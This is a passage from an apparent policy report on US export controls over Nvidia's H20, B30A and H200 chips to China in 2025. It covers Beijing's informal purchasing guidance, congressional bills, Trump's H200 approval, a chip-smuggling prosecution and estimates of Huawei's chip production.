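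"Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" Bessent said on Bloomberg TV, suggesting that other industries might follow. But Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry, told Gordon that resistance from Congress, the press and the bureaucracy would probably discourage any further weakening of the controls. Less than four months later, Trump approved H200 sales to China and raised the government's share to 25%.

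## July to November 2025: Beijing tells companies not to buy

The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licenses on August 8, 2025. Chinese regulators had already spent several weeks discouraging companies from buying the chip, and by November they had extended the pressure to other Nvidia products and to foreign AI chips in general. Only two of the Chinese measures were public. The others are known from press reports, mostly citing unnamed sources, so their exact scope is uncertain.

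| When | Measure | Body | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Guidance to stop ordering H20s | Cyberspace Administration of China | Reported |
| July 31 | Summons of Nvidia over alleged H20 backdoors | Cyberspace Administration of China | Published |
| By August 12 | Notices discouraging use of the H20, above all for government work | Several agencies | Reported |
| September 15 | Preliminary finding that Nvidia broke competition law | State Administration for Market Regulation | Published |
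| Mid-September | Instruction to cancel RTX Pro 6000D orders | Cyberspace Administration of China | Reported |
| October | Checks on chip shipments at ports | Customs officers | Reported |
| Early November | Ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers | Unnamed authorities | Reported |

### The pressure on the H20

On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, amid claims that outsiders could track the chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

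The private pressure seems to have started earlier. Notebookcheck, summarizing a Financial Times report, wrote that the regulator had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders within a week of July 15. It used "window guidance," an informal instruction that officials give without publishing an order. The industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, also issued warnings.

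A Bloomberg article of August 12, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), gives a milder account. Authorities had sent notices to a range of companies, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work, but the notices did not amount to a ban. In some, they asked companies why they bought H20s instead of local chips and whether they had found security problems. One person with direct knowledge said officials had begun discussing wider limits.

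It is unclear which account is more accurate. Different companies may have heard different things, and a company that depends on a regulator's goodwill may treat a pointed question like an order.

### From the H20 to other chips

On September 15 the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, said it had preliminarily found that Nvidia had violated the antimonopoly law. The case concerned Mellanox, a networking company that Nvidia had bought with the regulator's conditional approval in 2020, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). The regulator continued its investigation.

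According to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* from November, the regulator considered that Nvidia had unfairly discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US export controls. On that view, Nvidia could hardly satisfy both governments, since the US barred it from selling the full versions in China.

That same week the internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The chip is made for workstations but can also run AI models. Washington wasn't blocking it, because Nvidia had designed it to avoid triggering US restrictions. The Financial Times at first said the instruction covered "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China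 Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

In October, the press reported that customs officers were checking chip shipments at major ports. Global Trade Alert (2025), a project that tracks trade measures, dates the reported ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers to November 5. Such a ban could affect much more than government computing, because data centers that serve ordinary businesses may also receive public money.

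Nvidia's November filing gives these reports some support. The company told investors that the Chinese government had "restricted customers from purchasing, importing, or using" its data center products, including those designed to comply with US controls. Nvidia did not say which agency had done so or when.

### What Chinese companies wanted

In early September, four people with knowledge of procurement discussions said that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia's chips despite Beijing's pressure not to buy them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025). Two of the four said the companies wanted reassurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders. The companies were also following Nvidia's plans for the B30A, a more powerful Blackwell chip.

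Nvidia expected large orders too. In late July, Reuters reported that it had ordered 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. At roughly $12,000 each, the price IFP used in its April estimate, those chips would have brought in about $3.6 billion.

Demand for the RTX Pro 6000D is less clear. Bloomberg reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. But a day earlier, CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025) said that some large companies had decided against ordering it because it was expensive for what it did. In tests it performed worse than the RTX 5090, which the US bars from China. If CP24's account is right, Beijing gave up little by forbidding this chip, and less than it did with the H20.

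The companies wanted Nvidia chips partly because Chinese chips were still hard to use for training. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. In December, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud said training leading Chinese models "still relies on Nvidia cards," according to The Standard's *ByteDance, Alibaba keen to order Nvidia H200 chips after Trump green light*. He expected big companies to buy H200s in a "low key manner."

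### What Nvidia sold

In the first quarter of its fiscal year 2026, which began in late January 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s before the license requirement took effect. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold none to customers based in China in the second quarter, which ended on July 27. It sold none there because Washington required licenses that it did not yet have. It did sell about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China that quarter.

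Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in its third quarter, which ended on October 26 and was the first real test of Beijing's guidance. That was less than 0.1% of its $57.0 billion in revenue for the quarter, and between 1% and 2.5% of what it had said in August it could ship. At $12,000 each, $50 million is about 4,200 chips, while IFP estimates that Chinese companies had ordered roughly 1.3 million by April.

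Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. She didn't say how much each had contributed. Competition alone probably doesn't explain the collapse, since the same companies had wanted their H20 orders filled in September and Huawei was struggling to make enough chips. Nvidia also had a reason to stress competition, which helped its case for looser controls.

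Washington may also have contributed to the shortfall. By late August only some Chinese customers had licenses, according to the earnings call transcript on AlphaStreet, and the US had not settled how it would collect its 15% share. But these problems would have delayed shipments rather than stopped companies from placing orders. For the fourth quarter, Nvidia again assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China.

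### Beijing's motives

Wanting to support Huawei and other domestic chipmakers explains more of Beijing's actions than any other motive, and it is also the oldest motive. Chinese regulators were already steering AI companies away from the H20 in September 2024, according to a Bloomberg report described in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024). That was more than six months before the US required a license for the chip. The 2025 notices included questions about local alternatives, which also suggest this motive. When news of the notices broke in August, shares in the Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon rose by 20%, the daily limit.

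Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, thought Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to reserve enough of the market to absorb Huawei's output, while still letting companies buy H20s to meet the rest of their needs. This was a sensible reading in August, but the third-quarter figures don't fit the idea that Beijing was still letting companies buy H20s. They bought almost none, even though Huawei couldn't supply enough chips to meet the remaining demand.

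Chinese companies had ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s by April 2025 despite the earlier guidance, so something must have strengthened the pressure that summer. Lutnick's July remark about addiction, which reportedly offended senior officials, may have been one cause. The three agencies coordinated their efforts after he made it, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, another summary of the Financial Times report. But a source close to the regulators, quoted by Fudzilla, said only that the speech gave them "one more reason" to push domestic chips. Companies had also stepped up testing of Huawei and Cambricon chips after the US cut off the H20 in April. The remark probably affected the campaign's timing and tone more than its aim.

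Security fears are harder to judge from outside, because the internet regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and documents without publishing technical findings of its own. Still, its concern had a basis in American politics. Xinhua pointed out in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) that some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would have required a way to verify the location of controlled AI chips, and Trump officials were exploring the same idea to catch smugglers. Nvidia also warned investors that the US might require mechanisms that could disable its chips.

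A government that depended on a rival's chips would have reason to worry about the next version of the bill, even though Congress had not passed this one and checking a chip's location doesn't require the ability to turn it off. Beijing had previously kept Tesla cars, iPhones and Micron's memory chips out of some sensitive places, and the August guidance was likewise strictest for government work. Security explains that strictness well, but it is a less convincing reason to stop Alibaba from buying chips for its commercial cloud.

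Nvidia wrote that US proposals for mandatory chip features had led the Chinese government to question the H20 publicly and discourage customers from buying it. If so, a bill that hawks in Washington intended to stop smuggling helped reduce legal sales before it became law. But Nvidia wanted to discredit such bills, and the 2024 guidance shows that Beijing had started discouraging purchases without this one.

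Trade leverage explains the competition finding best. Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reports that the regulator published the finding while American and Chinese officials were meeting in Madrid, and that China had announced an antidumping investigation the weekend before. A public finding with an undecided penalty is more useful in a negotiation than private advice to buyers, which the other side may not hear about.

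Beijing could also have refused the H20 in the hope of getting a better chip, which would suit companies waiting for the B30A, but this was probably not its main aim, because it later limited purchases of the much stronger H200. Beijing had publicly indicated that the return of the H20 was not part of any bilateral deal. The notices to companies suggest that it may never have asked for the chip, which makes Lutnick's account of trading H20s for magnets less convincing.

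### Did earlier export controls cause the refusal?

Nvidia and other supporters of the sales blamed the American controls. In its November filing, Nvidia wrote that the licensing process encouraged Chinese customers to look for alternatives, and that the company could no longer make a competitive data center chip that both governments would approve.

Beijing evidently tolerated Nvidia's dominance of the Chinese market until the US limited chip sales in 2022 and 2023. Its reported guidance against the H20 came only after those limits, and the cutoff in April 2025 had already given it a further reason to distrust American supply.

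But Beijing was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, called for more domestic chips. It may have accepted Nvidia because it had no alternative. If so, regulators would have begun favoring Huawei once Huawei's chips were good enough, with or without American controls. The controls probably made that happen sooner by giving Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia, but it's impossible to tell from these events how much sooner.

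Even if the controls were to blame, lifting them would not necessarily help. Beijing increased its pressure in the weeks after Washington agreed to resume sales. If the controls had already convinced Chinese leaders that American supply was unsafe, a license that Washington could revoke was unlikely to change their minds, particularly after Bessent had described the restriction as a negotiating chip. Supporters could reply that the H20 was too weak to be worth the risk, but that is hard to reconcile with their claim that it was good enough to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.

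### Did it disprove the dependence argument?

Huang, Sacks and Lutnick had proposed keeping China dependent on American chips. Opponents of the sales concluded from Beijing's refusal that the US couldn't do this. The refusal is strong evidence against the plan, but weaker evidence against the observation it was based on.

Chinese companies did depend on Nvidia and wanted its chips even under official pressure. Otherwise, regulators would not have needed to discourage them from buying. The plan's supporters underestimated the Chinese government's willingness to overrule the buyers. A developer's preference for CUDA gives Washington little influence if regulators can stop the developer's employer from ordering the hardware.

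A few months of evidence can't settle an argument about the next decade, and Beijing could relax its guidance if the chip shortage became severe enough. But the autumn of 2025 does show that supporters of the sales couldn't count on the cooperation their plan needed from Beijing.

Beijing's refusal of the H20 also raises a difficulty for the opponents. They had said that the chip would relieve China's worst shortage, and Biden administration officials had estimated that losing it would make running advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies. Chinese leaders may have accepted a real setback in order to build up Huawei, which would be compatible with everything the opponents said about the H20's value. Or they may have thought that existing stocks, smuggled chips and domestic production would be enough, which would mean that the opponents had overestimated how much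 China needed the chip.

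## October to December 2025: Blackwell is withheld and the H200 is approved

By October 2025 Nvidia had permission to sell the H20 in China but almost no Chinese orders for it. It hoped to do better with the B30A, a chip with the newer Blackwell design that would be weaker than the Blackwell chips it sold elsewhere but stronger than the H20. In early November the White House refused to allow sales of the B30A to China. A month later, Trump approved sales of the H200 there.

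### The refusal of the B30A

Trump had said months earlier that he might let Nvidia sell a weaker Blackwell chip to China. His administration had hinted at a version 30% to 50% weaker than the original, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip as Huang warns China could seize*. On October 29, the day before he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, Trump called Blackwell "super-duper" and said he might speak to Xi about it. His remarks helped make Nvidia the first company worth $5 trillion.

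After meeting Xi, Trump told reporters, "We're not talking about the Blackwell." He and Xi had discussed China's access to Nvidia's chips in general, and Trump said he had told Xi the matter was "really between you and Nvidia," with the US as "the arbitrator or the referee," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). But the US does more than referee, since it decides whether Nvidia may sell the chips to China at all. The Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting didn't mention chips.

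Trump had wanted to raise Jensen Huang's request to sell Blackwell chips, according to current and former officials cited in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers told him that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also opposed them. Trump dropped the subject after nearly all his top advisers objected, although the US was preparing other concessions in return for rare-earth magnets.

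Lutnick's position matched his aim in July of keeping the US a step ahead. Rubio's role suggests that the hawks still had influence inside the administration after the spring departures from the National Security Council. But they used it to keep the newest chips from China, and there is no sign that Rubio fought as hard over the older ones.

Huang told a developers' event that week that Nvidia had not applied for licenses to sell its newest chips in China, because Beijing had made clear the company was unwelcome for now, Free Malaysia Today reported. If the officials' account is right, he was asking Trump to allow the sales anyway, perhaps hoping to settle the policy before applying. Two people familiar with the Chinese market told reporters that Beijing did not want to accept inferior chips and believed domestic companies would soon catch up with the H20. One said there would still be interest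 in the B30A.

On November 2, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said of the most advanced chips, "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States." Taken literally, this would have stopped the Blackwell sales to American allies that the administration was promoting. Asked about China, he said, "No, we won't do that," but said the US would let China "deal with Nvidia," according to PC Gamer's *Trump says that nobody 'other than the United States' should have Nvidia's*. Two days later, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration was not interested in selling China "the most advanced Blackwell chip" at that time, The Wire China reported.

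These statements left it unclear whether Nvidia could sell the B30A, which was not the most advanced Blackwell chip. According to Business Recorder (2025), the technology news site The Information reported on November 6 that the White House had told other agencies it would not permit the B30A either. A White House official confirmed the decision. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers, and it began changing the design, hoping the administration would reconsider.

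The hawks and safety advocates had wanted this result, but reporters credited Trump's own advisers with it. The administration had now ruled out the newest generation and allowed the H20, but it had said nothing about the chips in between.

### The GAIN AI Act

While the White House argued over Blackwell, Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act. It would have required chipmakers to give American customers a right of first refusal before they could get a license to sell advanced chips to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* criticized the act for covering even older chips designed to comply with earlier export limits.

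Senator Jim Banks, who led the GAIN AI Act, wanted it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill. Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included it in his manager's amendment, a package of changes to the bill, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed its NDAA with the GAIN AI Act inside on October 9. Because senators were voting on the whole defense bill, the result is weaker evidence of support for the act than a separate vote would have been. The House had passed its version without the act on September 10, as Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) noted, so supporters still had to get it into the final text that the two chambers negotiated.

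Hours after Trump and Xi finished their meeting in Busan, members of both parties tried again, introducing a version of the act in the House. One of their main motives was fear that Trump would allow Blackwell sales, according to *Nvidia chief still hopes to sell Blackwell chips to China* (Hawkins and Xiao, 2025).

The technology industry was divided over the act. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported it, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Under the act, the two companies stood to get chips before their Chinese rivals. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. In September, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop it, and the White House later lobbied against it. Administration officials worried that it would interfere with their plan to spread American chips around the world and with the recent deals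 on sales to China.

Nvidia argued that the act solved a problem that didn't exist, because American buyers could already get the chips they wanted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* called this "technically true," since Chinese buyers could get only downgraded chips such as the H20. But those chips still competed for factory capacity, as ARI's July letter had pointed out. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objected that the act would speed up China's own AI efforts and keep American chipmakers from getting a fair market price. The objection about price is plausible, since the act would stop Chinese bidders from outbidding Americans for the same chips, but lower prices were part of what Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain.

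It is unclear how many H200 sales the act would have stopped. It put American buyers first, but it did not forbid Nvidia from selling China the chips that they turned down. When Trump approved the H200, he said American customers were already moving on to Blackwell. If they had little interest in the H200, Nvidia could have offered it to them, waited, and then applied for licenses to sell it to China. The act would have blocked more H200 sales if American demand for computing power was so high that buyers would take any available chip.

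Huang came to Washington on December 3 to discuss export controls with Trump and meet members of Congress. He told reporters outside the House Speaker's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI." By then, lawmakers had decided to leave the act out of the final defense bill. The decision ended a fight that had pitted China hawks and AI safety advocates against Nvidia, according to *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics.

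Lawmakers still planned to use the NDAA to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The chip-priority measure may have been left out because it had two powerful opponents, Nvidia and the White House. The omission was a significant setback for the act's supporters because, as Kraus (2026) pointed out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through the annual defense bill. The NDAA became law that month.

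### The SAFE Chips Act

On December 4, the day after Huang's visit, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a more direct bill, the SAFE Chips Act. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, led the group, which included Tom Cotton. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to deny every license to export advanced data center chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies headquartered there. It would also have barred the department for 30 months from loosening the definition of an advanced chip.

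The bill repeated the speed and density limits that BIS had set in 2023 and added limits on memory bandwidth and on the link between chips. The table compares the H20 and H200 with the main limits, using Nvidia's nominal figures and counting only the link to other chips as the "interconnect."

| Limit in the bill | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance: 4,800 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
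| Memory bandwidth: 4,100 GB/s | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Interconnect bandwidth: 1,100 GB/s | 900 | 900 |
| Memory and interconnect bandwidth together: 5,000 GB/s | 4,900 | 5,700 |

The senators evidently set the new limits just above the H20's specifications. Their bill would have let H20 sales continue while blocking the H200 several times over. IFP had wanted BIS to limit memory bandwidth by regulation in April. The bill would have put such a limit into law, but at a level too high to cover the H20.

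Because the sponsors accepted H20 sales, they could present the bill as support for the president. In the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), Ricketts said the bill would codify "President Trump's current AI chip limitations." Trump changed those limitations four days later, on December 8. The announcement described the bill as covering any chip more powerful than those "currently licensed," but the performance limits in the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) did not rise with each new license. The bill therefore still covered the H200, and a Republican who supported it would now be voting to overrule Trump.

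### The announcement of December 8

On November 21, two weeks after the refusal of the B30A became public, Bloomberg reported that officials were in early discussions about selling the H200 to China. Lutnick confirmed on November 24 that Trump was considering sales of advanced Nvidia chips. He said Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide personally, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025).

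On the afternoon of December 8, Trump announced on Truth Social, his social network, that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China, and other Countries," under conditions that would protect national security. *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025) reproduces the full text. Trump wrote that "$25%" would go to the United States, and a White House official confirmed that he meant 25%. Blackwell and its planned successor, Rubin, were not part of the deal. The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies.

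He did not say how many chips Nvidia could sell, who would count as an approved customer, or what the conditions were. The Commerce Department was still working out the details, and in January 2026 it published the rule that carried out the decision.

The White House had a clearer plan for collecting the money than in August. An official told reporters that the chips would travel from Taiwan, where they are made, to the United States, where the government would charge the 25% as an import tax. After a security review, the chips would go on to China. Unlike the informal 15% on the H20, a tariff is hard to avoid. But the route weakened the government's defense against the constitutional ban on export taxes, because an H200 leaving an American warehouse would clearly be an export from a state.

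Trump wrote that he had informed Xi of the decision and that "President Xi responded positively!" Free Malaysia Today's *Trump says US will allow sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025) said the two presidents had reached an agreement, and The Washington Times (2025) wrote that Trump had given in to Chinese demands for the second time. Trump's post supports neither claim, because it mentions nothing that Xi asked for or gave in return. Trump may have hoped to improve relations with Xi, but he announced no Chinese concession for the H200, whereas in July Lutnick had said that the H20 was part of the deal on magnets.

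### Why officials called it a compromise

Officials saw the H200 as a compromise, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (Reuters, 2025). They feared that banning all sales would give Huawei the Chinese market, but Trump had refused to allow Blackwell. The H200 was a full generation behind Nvidia's newest chips, so the US would keep a lead. It was also good enough that Chinese companies might want it, even though Beijing had discouraged them from buying the H20. Trump also complained that the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted.

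The H200 was closer to Blackwell in training than in inference. According to figures Reuters gave, Blackwell chips are about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 at training and five times as fast at inference. IFP found the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20. If the H20 counts as 1 for training, the H200 comes to about 6 and Blackwell to about 9. On that scale, the decision moved China more than halfway from the chip it was allowed to the chip Trump was withholding.

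Before Busan, the administration had hinted at selling a reduced Blackwell chip. By the same figures, a Blackwell weakened by 30% to 50% would rate between 4.5 and 6.3 for training. The H200 may therefore have been about as useful for training as the kind of chip that Trump's advisers had just persuaded him not to discuss, although the reduced Blackwell would still have been much better at inference. These numbers are approximate, and some tests put the full Blackwell up to ten times ahead of the H200. But they help explain why refusing to sell Blackwell chips did not by itself keep powerful chips from China.

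The administration had also moved away from its July reasoning. Lutnick had defended the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip, while Reuters described the H200 as the company's second-most advanced AI chip. In July, Representative John Moolenaar had been willing to accept sales of chips only slightly better than the best China could make. The H200 clearly exceeded that limit, since it was at least a generation ahead of China's best technology, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025). The exception was if one judged China by the large systems that Huawei built from many weaker chips.

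The decision closely resembles the "sliding scale" that Rhodium described in July, on which Washington allows stronger chips as Chinese ones improve. Beijing's refusal of the H20 also mattered. The administration wanted China to depend on American chips, so it had to offer one that China would accept, which rewarded Beijing for refusing the H20.

### Reactions

Moolenaar criticized the decision more strongly than he had criticized the H20 licenses. He said that China would use the H200 to build up its military and would copy Nvidia's technology "to end Nvidia as a competitor." The copying argument is the weaker of the two, because the H20 uses the same Hopper silicon as the H200 and Chinese companies had owned Hopper chips since 2023. Huawei's main obstacle was manufacturing enough good chips, and taking an H200 apart would not solve that.

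Several Democratic senators called the decision a "colossal economic and national security failure." Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under Barack Obama, said it broke with the policies of both parties, which had been careful not to help modernize China's military. As in July, the critics came from both parties, but Trump had made this decision in public and under his own name, which made it hard for Republicans to blame anyone else.

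Nvidia said that selling to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America." Its shares rose 3% that day after the news site Semafor reported that a decision was coming, and another 2% after Trump's post. Boak (2025), in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*, wrote that the approval reflected Huang's growing power and closeness to the president. That is probably right, but Huang had the same access in October and failed to get Blackwell sales approved. His request seems to have succeeded once it no longer crossed the line Trump's senior advisers had drawn.

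A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that cooperation with the United States should bring "mutual benefits," a much cooler response than the one Trump had attributed to Xi. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expected regulators and state media to become more welcoming, and thought the H200 was "far more useful" to Chinese companies than the H20. Bo Zhengyuan of the consultancy Plenum was more cautious, saying that nobody knew how long the opening would last and that China would keep its focus on making its own advanced chips. Chinese buyers had good reason to agree with him, because H20 sales had been cut off in April.

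### The smuggling case

The day Trump approved the H200, federal prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled the chip to China. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty in October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in funding for the scheme came from China. Hsu received the money through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, CyberScoop reported.

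Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Prosecutors allege that buyers posing as American customers obtained the chips and sent them to US warehouses, where Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called SANDKYAN. The paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped find inspectors for the relabeled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Both men have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

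Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology." His statement was awkward for the government because the president agreed to sell them the same day. The two positions are legally compatible, though, since Trump approved sales to vetted customers with licenses and the men were charged over unlicensed chips. A government can also reasonably prefer sales it can inspect.

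Both sides in the chip dispute could cite the case. Supporters of the sales could say that Chinese buyers were getting H200s anyway. But the $160 million in chips that the network handled or tried to handle was small compared with the billions of dollars in legal sales that Nvidia hoped for, so the smuggling did not make the controls pointless. The case also suggested that Chinese buyers wanted the H200 much more than the H20. The $160 million was more than two and a half times the roughly $60 million in H20s that Nvidia sold under its licenses, and the network's customers accepted the legal risk of buying on the black market.

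Trump's decision also complicated the prosecution. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to produce internal White House material on the chip deals. Liz Cannon, who once supervised export control cases at the department, suggested that prosecutors might need a Commerce licensing officer to testify that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. In June 2026, Hoyt withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

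## How much computing power H200 sales would add in China

*Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Trump approved the H200 after concluding that selling it was less of a security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. The article attributes this account to one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to letting Nvidia flood the Chinese market and overwhelm Huawei.

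The claim about Huawei is roughly right for a single system but wrong for the number of systems Huawei can build, which matters more for how much computing power the sales would add.

### A fast system made of slower chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips so that they can work together on one model. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 Blackwell chips. The H200 is about 32% faster than the 910C, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), so a 910C does about 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A Blackwell chip does about 2,500 trillion. The totals are:

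CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 750 trillion = 288,000 trillion operations a second

Nvidia's system: 72 × 2,500 trillion = 180,000 trillion operations a second

By its specifications, Huawei's CloudMatrix is 1.6 times as fast as Nvidia's system and equal to about 290 H200s. It is probably slower in practice, because the 910C reached only 60% of the H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, not the 76% that the specifications suggest. At 60%, a CloudMatrix equals about 230 H200s. The comparison with Nvidia's system also leaves out Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which Huawei's chips lack.

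*How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* noted that Huawei has prioritized fast links between chips over raw chip speed. This approach uses more electricity, because Huawei's chips are made with an older process and generally need more power for the same work. China can probably supply that power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire listed electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the US.

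The number of chips needed is a bigger problem, since each CloudMatrix takes more than five times as many as Nvidia's system. Even with very generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, McGuire expected the company to build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, plus about 600 of a larger successor. Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable systems in the same period.

### How many chips Huawei can make

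In June 2025 the Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used the top of that range as a median case for 2025 and doubled it for a high case. For Nvidia, he started from Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million chips in 2025 and assumed growth of 50% a year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
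|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its output grows, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. According to Huawei's published plans, its 2026 chips would be slower than the 910C, and it would not sell anything better than the H200 until the end of 2027. McGuire took this as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make good chips inside China.

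The forecast covers only Huawei and Nvidia. Other Chinese chipmakers would add to Huawei's total, though McGuire calculated that even if Cambricon met its target of 300,000 chips, it would add only about 12% to Huawei's high-case computing power for 2025. A bigger limitation is that Nvidia sells worldwide, so its output is not the same as American computing power. A small share of Nvidia's output could also still be enough for some purposes, including training a single advanced model.

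Huawei also got part of its supply from abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei through a Chinese company acting as a front. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that together they had about as much computing power as one million H100s. That one breach gave Huawei more potential computing power than it produces in a year, by most estimates. It also makes the production figures hard to interpret, because nobody outside Huawei knows how many of its 2025 chips contained dies from Taiwan.

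### The memory shortage

Besides processor dies, a finished AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The US restricted exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it would run out of HBM.

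The shortage continued in 2026. CXMT, China's biggest memory chipmaker, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the memory used in the H200, by the end of the year. Popa (2026), citing Reuters in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reported that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. If 25% were usable, CXMT would have to make 2.8 times as much memory as SK Hynix to get the same usable amount. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like the previous type of HBM.

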